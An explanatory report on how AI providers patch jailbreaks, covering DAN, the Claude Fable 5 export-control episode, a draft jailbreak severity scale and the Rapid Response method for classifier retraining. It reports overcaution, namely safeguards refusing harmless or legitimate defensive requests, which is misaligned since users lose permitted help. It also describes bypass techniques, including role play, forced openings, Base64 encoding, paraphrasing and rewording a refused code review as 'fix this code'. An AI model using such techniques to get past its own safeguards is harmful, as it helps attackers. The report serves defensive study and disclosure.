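# How AI providers patch language models after jailbreak reports, and what the patches miss

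## What a jailbreak is and what it means to patch one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. The companies that offer these models, called providers, add safeguards meant to stop them from helping with weapons, fraud and other harms. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Users have shared jailbreaks since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Providers have responded with patches, which may change the model itself, a filter around it or the interface people use to reach it.

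### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, after which it only continues whatever text it receives. Instruction fine-tuning, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as standard practice, then uses examples of instructions and responses to teach it to answer instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a further stage, in which people judge which of a model's outputs they prefer and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, then adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model.

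Safety training applies the same tools to harmful requests. The examples include refusals, and the preferences reward them. The model learns a tendency to refuse, rather than following a written rule to decline questions about explosives. How widely it refuses depends on how well the training examples represent the requests that nobody thought to include.

A classifier is a separate AI system that examines requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them at Anthropic. One examines the incoming request, while the other scores the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. In an automated test using jailbreaks held out from training, the guarded system refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. *Constitutional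 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which one classifier evaluates the answer together with the request, because an answer in riddles or code words can look harmless by itself.

Both kinds of safeguard also block some legitimate requests, and these errors are called false positives. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* gives the example of a nuclear physics student who cannot get an answer. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests.

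### Reach and success

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, whereas many jailbreaks obtain only one answer to one question. Sharma and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it works reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields detailed, specific answers, so that the attacker in effect has a model with no safeguards. They single out universal jailbreaks because a project such as making a chemical weapon has many steps, and a person without expertise needs dependable help with nearly all of them.

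The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the blocked behaviour as judged by a stated test. The test varies between papers. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, counted any on-topic answer and did not score its accuracy. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, required an answer to the actual question, so if the question was how to build a botnet, an explanation of what a botnet is did not count. In their contest for outside attackers, Sharma and colleagues checked whether an answer held at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The same vague reply could therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in another, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

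### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

The word "patch" comes from software, where it usually means correcting the faulty code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a website field meant for something like a name, and a flawed program runs it. The fix is to send the program's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

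No such correction is available for language models, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads divert it from its user's task. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. A database keeps commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text it has been given. Every defence therefore has to impose that separation on a system that lacks it. Filtering out known bad phrases works poorly because attackers can keep rewording them.

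The same argument applies to jailbreaks, even though the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and typically the victim in a prompt injection. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives harmful help in response to prompt *x*. Any harmful question can be asked in an unlimited number of prompts, including translations, stories and ciphers. A proper bug fix is equivalent to setting *p*(*x*) to zero for all of them. Retraining lowers *p*(*x*) for the prompts in the training set and, to the extent that the training generalises, for similar prompts, but it may leave *p*(*x*) unchanged for the rest.

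Even a low success rate after a patch can matter a good deal, because attempts take little effort. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a patch cuts a prompt's success rate to 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider can limit the number of tries by noticing the failures and closing the account, but the patch alone does not limit them. In a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its models, Anthropic concedes that although no software is immune to flaws, software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

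Software vocabulary fits jailbreaks awkwardly, as a note from the CERT Coordination Center shows. The center publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, and *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covers a jailbreak that relied on confusion about historical periods. The note has an identifier and gives the dates when OpenAI was notified (16 December 2024) and when the note was published (30 January 2025). Its "Solution" section states that OpenAI has mitigated the problem and quotes a spokesperson on the company's commitment to safety. It names no corrected component, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI retrained the model, added a filter or did something else. In the center's own tests, ChatGPT several times removed the offending prompt as a breach of policy and then answered it.

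### Two ways in which safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a model that refuses a plain question may answer the same question in another form. They call the first competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Their running example is a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. If the prompt also tells the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement, the model tends to follow that harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal would then be a very improbable continuation. On 32 harmful requests, this method succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. When the required opening was only "Hello!", the success rate fell to 6%.

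The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's first training uses a larger and far more varied body of text than its safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues put the stop-sign question into Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it and often answered, presumably because its safety training had contained few refusals of encoded requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand the encoding, which made it safer than the more capable GPT-4 against this attack. A filter too simple to decode Base64 would also have missed the request.

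Both explanations are inferred, because outsiders could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. The evidence for them is that attacks based on them worked. Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on each of 32 requests, and at least one attack succeeded on every request against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. On a further 317 requests they ran only the three strongest attacks, and at least one succeeded on 96% of the requests against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude v1.3. These models are from 2023, but the reasoning is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

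The same experiments include what looks like an early patch. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. The model even refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, a false positive. But a combination of other techniques still succeeded on 84% of the 32 requests.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known early jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), told ChatGPT to play a character exempt from its maker's rules. Sharma and colleagues cite it as an example of a universal jailbreak. Its history is unusually well documented because people shared it openly. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks and grouped those by similar wording.

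The family of prompts around the original DAN first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums about a month later, and the last one in the collection dates from 11 October, 276 days after the first. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching by OpenAI may be why the variants stopped appearing, but their only evidence is the timing. Among the prompts that still worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest had been online for over 240 days. That figure measures how long the prompt circulated, not how long it kept working on each new version of the model.

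Meanwhile, attackers adapted. The family of prompts that followed DAN used more kinds of deception and averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for DAN. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN and found that the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts. Older versions succeeded less often, which the paper attributed to OpenAI having begun to block them. Some Discord users asked one another to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection, and one family of these prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

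Comparing dated versions of the same model can show whether OpenAI's updates helped. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied one popular role-play jailbreak, without changing its wording, to 100 sensitive questions on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5.

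| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% | – |
| The same, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% | – |
| The same, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% | – |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5, plain question | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| The same, average over jailbreaks | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |

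(Shen and colleagues' plain-question rates are high because their set includes topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, on which GPT-3.5 usually answered without any jailbreak.)

GPT-4 became much better at resisting a role-play jailbreak between March and June, and Chen and colleagues think a stronger safety layer is the likely cause. But in their data, GPT-4 also became much worse at following simple formatting instructions over the same months, and the share of opinion-survey questions it would answer fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. A role-play jailbreak only works if the model follows instructions, so the jailbreak's lower success rate may be partly a by-product of a broader change. Even in June, the widely known jailbreak still worked, unmodified, on nearly a third of the questions used to test it.

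The November result for GPT-3.5 looks much more like a deliberate patch. The success rate of jailbreak prompts fell sharply, while answers to plain questions hardly changed. When Shen and colleagues attached the disabled prompts to a harmless question, the sum of one and one, the model refused that too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which seems to have reacted to the jailbreak's wording regardless of the question. Rewording the prompts therefore weakened the safeguard. Paraphrasing raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and changing 10% of the words in the best prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from less popular families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording. Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on machine-generated paraphrases and translations, which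 directly addresses the vulnerability to rewording, though an attacker can change more than the wording.

The cycle that took shape in those months still has the same stages. Someone reports a jailbreak, or the provider finds one. Staff triage it by judging how much harm it allows and how urgent it is. They make a fix, test it against the reported attack and ordinary requests, and release it. Attackers then try the patched system, and the next attack they find restarts the cycle.

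## How reports arrive, how severity is judged, and the Claude Fable 5 case

Providers learn of jailbreaks from public posts and from private reports, which may be paid or unpaid. Coordination bodies and governments pass on what other people have found. Providers also look for jailbreaks themselves by attacking their own models and searching their usage logs.

### Where reports come from

The DAN prompts were posted on Reddit, where OpenAI could read them. A public post gives the provider a jailbreak's exact wording for free, but it gives attackers the same wording at the same time. Many people who find jailbreaks still publish them on X, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers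 before release. They are campaigning for an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, which gives them a reason to make the current reporting routes look bad, but they did test some of those routes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies instead on buttons inside its products, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these buttons. One marks an answer as unsafe and the other reports unlawful content, but neither lets the user describe the method that produced the answer. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025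 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots with redacted steps for building a chemical weapon, and it received only an automated reply.

Paid programmes, called bug bounties, are more orderly. Anthropic runs one through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Researchers have to apply, but once accepted they can report at any time. They also get free access to a test copy with the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's latest public release, so an attack that works on the copy should also work on the live product. Participants must agree to confidentiality, which puts some researchers off. Since July 2026 Anthropic has also run an unpaid channel that is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement, but it covers only jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from one model, Claude Fable 5.

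Without a coordinating body, a finder whose technique works on several companies' models would have to approach each company separately, and a confidentiality agreement with the first may forbid it. The CERT Coordination Center, which published the note on ChatGPT, has accepted reports of software flaws since 1988. It notifies the affected companies and agrees on a publication date. In July 2026, researchers at MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an early-stage project that depends on companies choosing to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for its members to share jailbreak information with each other, but outsiders cannot see how much they share.

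Red-teaming finds jailbreaks before anyone has to report them. Staff, contractors and government institutes attack a model on the provider's behalf, usually before release. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

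After release, a provider can search its logs for signs of misuse. Anthropic listed such monitoring among its safeguards in a May 2025 report, alongside its bug bounty and threat intelligence. Monitoring can catch a jailbreak that its finder hasn't reported, but the provider has to keep customers' data to do this. Anthropic therefore required 30-day data retention for Fable 5, and conceded that the change hurt its standing with customers.

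Governments are the newest route for jailbreak reports. Officials may test models themselves or receive a third party's report, as happened with Fable 5. CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process for handling such reports, in which officials would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models and decide when to make it public.

### What a usable report contains

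The provider's staff need to reproduce the attack before they can do much else. To do so, they need the full prompts in order and any files or tools involved. They also need to know the product, model version and date, because safeguards change without notice. The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes, because a prompt that worked once in 200 tries calls for a different response from one that works every time.

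To judge severity, staff also need to see complete answers, so they can tell whether the help was accurate and detailed. They need to know which other requests the same technique unblocked, whether a weaker model or an ordinary tool would have given the same help, and who else knows about the technique. A screenshot of one alarming answer provides very little of this information, and a thumbs-down click provides even less. But a full report is dangerous because it contains a working attack and perhaps the harmful answers too, so the finder needs a secure way to send it.

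### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Software companies triage flaws with the help of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in mid-2026. In early July Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations its strongest models for defensive security work. The draft covers only jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks. It scores each one on four axes:

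| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused (4, the maximum) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability only (0) | Many different targets or types of attack |
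| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential (0) | Already public (full score) |

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak scores lower if many of its outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Ease of weaponisation, the third axis, concerns skill in handling language models.

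The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale that were published with the draft. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is a CJS-0.

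If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is a CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. On a roughly logarithmic scale, adding scores is like multiplying the underlying risks, so if one risk is zero, the product should be zero, but a zero score doesn't make the sum zero. Without this rule, a well-known prompt that worked every time on every topic would score points on the other three axes even if it only produced what a search engine would find.

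An assessor may raise the severity level given by the total but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with others that are still open. The rule makes it harder for a provider to play down a bad result afterward. It does less to prevent the provider from scoring the axes too leniently in the first place, because under current practice its own staff do the scoring.

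Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library used by a vast number of Java programs, which became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw that month. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have given the attacker a great deal and scored high. The same result today would be a CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

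A CJS level therefore applies only on the day of the assessment. It can fall without any patch because other companies release better models, and it can rise because the finder posts the technique online. This makes sense for triage, which assesses how much a particular jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. It also means that as publicly available models improve, attackers can become much more capable while the scores of individual jailbreaks go down.

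Other severity scales use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scheme from a security group that tests models against known attacks, gives a technique a higher score if it works on more models and across more vendors. The CJS draft has no axis for this. CNAS proposes four axes. Three roughly match Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, records whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself.

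Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the more basic complaint that the CJS draft ignores what the model is connected to. The draft would give the same score to a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model with control over a company's servers, though these are very different events. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. The article also argues that the companies whose models are being assessed should not own the scale, and that it would be better to merge it with a scoring project at OWASP, a non-profit that sets guidance on software security. The article's author is a founding member of that project. By November the work had at least moved from one company to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI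 jailbreaks*, reported the forum's CVSS-style proposal, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### Claude Fable 5: from launch to withdrawal

Anthropic drafted its scale because it, the US government and outside experts disagreed for three weeks in June 2026 about how serious one jailbreak was.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

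According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, red-teamers from the US government, the UK's AISI and private firms had also spent thousands of hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak. They had found lesser ones. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's account at launch, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that a universal one would probably be found eventually, so a report of a narrow jailbreak in the first week was roughly what the company had predicted.

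The report came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. US officials learned of the report within days of the launch. CNAS also mentions researchers at several other companies, and writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

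At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. That evening, the software developer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

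### Was it a serious jailbreak?

The government published little of its reasoning, but Anthropic's own descriptions support a case for it. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept that model from the general public. If a simple change of wording got past them, officials had reason to wonder what else would, and they couldn't know within three days how broadly the technique worked. The administration also said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

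Anthropic complied but objected in a statement the same day. It said the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

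Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what the report had shown. It found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos and had only given access to routine defensive work.

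This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about the technique. The flaws in the sample code were easy to find, so the test could not show what the same prompts would have got from Fable 5 on code with harder flaws, which is what an official worried about Mythos would want to know. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its account. The exploit code is also awkward for the company. Anthropic did not mention it in its 12 June statement, and in the list of blocked uses it published in July, it put exploit development in the "high-risk" category, which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is in the "low-risk" category.

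Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, denied that there had been a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the report, and according to Techzine she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several further steps, partly by hand, to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

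Moussouris argued that defenders do exactly this every day when they find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and that removing that ability from a model would make it worse at fixing bugs. But a script for checking a fix often tries the attack and confirms that it fails. Run against a copy of the software without the fix, the same script may demonstrate the attack. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order.

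The disagreement is mostly about what Fable 5's safeguards should block. Fable 5 refused the plain request and granted the reworded one, so the rewording got past a safeguard. Moussouris thought the safeguard should not have blocked that request in the first place. Anthropic partly agreed. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it placed the Amazon finding inside that margin. Based on Anthropic's test results, the capability gain on the CJS scale would be at or near zero, and a gain of zero would make the finding a CJS-0. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic drew up the scale just after losing its main product for nearly three weeks over this finding, which is a fair reason to want somebody else to maintain the scale.

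### The patch and the return

Although Anthropic believed the bypass was minor, it worked closely with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. Anthropic stated that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, much as one would expect from Moussouris's argument.

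The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon's researchers described it. Anthropic gave no figure for variants and did not say that anyone else had measured the 99%. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber took this to mean that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

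When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the same exploit demonstration, so a user who tries the Amazon technique today may still get similar help. If Anthropic is right about the severity, this does no harm, but it also means the patch did little for security and mainly helped get the model back online.

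Technical arguments may not have been the only factor. According to an Axios report that Willison discusses, Anthropic's head of safeguards and the leader of its red team were due to meet Commerce Department officials on 15 June. An unnamed source in the report, familiar with the administration's thinking, suggested that Anthropic might resolve the matter by changing its attitude, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible.

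The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Along with the announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. When it found a significant jailbreak, it would investigate quickly, notify the relevant officials and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. It was setting up a team to watch its main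 channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it would begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

Anthropic introduced the open reporting channel for Fable 5 in the same announcement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic still requires confidentiality for jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over cyberattacks.

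### Pliny the Liberator's claim

A second dispute over Fable 5 took place during the same weeks. Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had broken the model using several AI agents. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots as evidence, along with what they said was Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives its model.

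An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In the company's view, a jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt would not count, because Anthropic publishes these prompts and does not try to prevent Claude from sharing them. But the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated it as fact that users had bypassed the model's restrictions.

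Both sides could be describing the same screenshots accurately. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer to a harmful request as a success, and Pliny's results would probably qualify under a test like theirs. Anthropic judges how much the answer would help someone do harm, which can't be determined from a screenshot unless an expert compares the content with what is already available. Anthropic has an interest in using the stricter test, and jailbreakers have an interest in the looser one. The stricter test is still more useful for deciding what to patch first, provided that someone other than the provider can check the result.

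Pliny's post may also have had less effect than 0DIN claimed. 0DIN blamed it for the export-control order, but Anthropic and CNAS both trace the order to the Amazon report, which Anthropic had reviewed with the government. 0DIN's testing is more informative than its account of the order. It found 11 jailbreaks from its collection that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown interrupted the testing, so 11 is a minimum, and the drop from Opus 4.8 is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

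## Retraining a classifier from a few reported attacks

Providers often patch the classifier first, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because it is separate from the model it protects. Engineers can train, test and deploy a replacement without changing the main model. Requests that the new classifier allows get the same answers as before, so nobody has to recheck whether the model can still write code or translate. If the replacement blocks too much, the provider can adjust its threshold or restore the old classifier.

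Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DARWIN* that one external guard can also protect several models, whereas safety training changes only the model that receives it and may make that model less useful. Classifiers tend to be much smaller than the main model. Aman Priyanshu, an AI safety researcher at Cisco, told *Communications of the ACM* that their size let Anthropic deliver its defence quickly. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company needs 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, although deploying it can take days more.

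### From one example to a thousand

The harder problem is getting enough training data, because a report may contain a single working prompt, and a classifier trained on that prompt alone might learn to recognise little else. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed observing an attack, generating many more like it, building a defence from them, and testing that defence. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of release, so the researchers aimed for fast recovery instead of a defence that never fails.

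The procedure starts after a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can recognise a harmful answer through human review or a slow and expensive automated check, but only after sending it. In their experiments, they used a large open model for this check.

The next step is proliferation, in which a language model receives one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes a prompt that applies it to the new request. Peng and colleagues ran this 1,000 times for each strategy, spreading the attempts over many harmful requests. Unlike automated red-teaming, which looks for new kinds of attack, proliferation produces close variants of a known one.

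Many of the generated examples were poor. In one case, the generator was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote one for a household device to warn the neighbours of an emergency. The example has some value because it still used a jailbreak's framing, but a classifier trained on it as an attack also learns to associate a harmless request with danger.

Peng and colleagues then gave both the proliferated attacks and ordinary requests to five defences. Two of the defences use a guard, here a small language model that classifies incoming prompts as safe or unsafe.

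| Method | What it does with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Trains the guard further on the attacks and an equal number of ordinary prompts | Largest reductions on both test sets, with very few extra refusals |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocks any prompt that fits one | Very good on the observed kinds of attack, much weaker on variants |
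| Embedding | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fits a simple statistical classifier to the lists | Also much weaker on variants |
| Guard Few-shot | Finds the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming prompt and shows them to the guard before it decides | Lost less on variants than Regex or Embedding |
| Defense Prompt | A language model writes a reminder about safety principles, which the system adds to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better on variants than on the observed kinds |

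The training set for Guard Fine-tuning held roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks. After training, Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold so that it refused the same share of requests in the training data as before. Without that correction, a guard could look better at stopping attacks just by blocking more requests of every kind.

### What the benchmark tested

The fourth step uses RapidResponseBench, a public set of tests that Peng and colleagues built for the purpose. It covers six attack strategies. For each, they prepared a training set, a test set of the same kind of attack, and an "out-of-distribution" set with a variant absent from the training set. Each set used 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between sets.

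| Strategy | Observed kind | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Automated refinement | An attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works | The same, with translated, misspelt or garbled words |
| Nesting | The request is part of a table or program to be completed | The request is part of a paragraph to be completed |
| Rule change (known as Skeleton Key) | The prompt asks the model to change how it handles harmful content | The same, with a further instruction that conflicts with refusing |
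| Many examples | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | More examples |
| Gradual escalation | The conversation moves towards the forbidden topic over several turns | The same, with the user's turns encoded |
| Encoding | The request is in one of two encodings | The request is in a third encoding |

The protected models were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all since superseded. Fine-tuning the guard on one example of each strategy reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 (99.6%) on the observed strategies and more than 15 (93.6%) on their variants.

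The first of those factors, the 240-fold reduction, is imprecise, although the fall to near zero is convincing. The test used six strategies, three models and 100 requests for each combination, or at most 1,800 attacks. A reduction that large therefore leaves only a handful of successes, and a few more or fewer would change the factor a great deal.

The factor of 15 matters more to a provider, because attackers change their prompts once these stop working. But every variant in the second set uses a strategy that the guard had already been trained on, and some are small changes, such as a longer list of examples. The variants were also chosen in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would study the patched guard and look for a way round it. The result therefore supports the claim that one example can protect against modest changes to the same technique, but it doesn't show how well the guard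 would block a strategy outside the six tested.

Proliferation accounts for much of the effect. When Peng and colleagues instead repeated the observed jailbreak until the training set was equally large, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. Since the training sets were the same size, the improvement came from the variety of the examples. Proliferation helped Regex and Embedding less, roughly halving the attack success rate against each.

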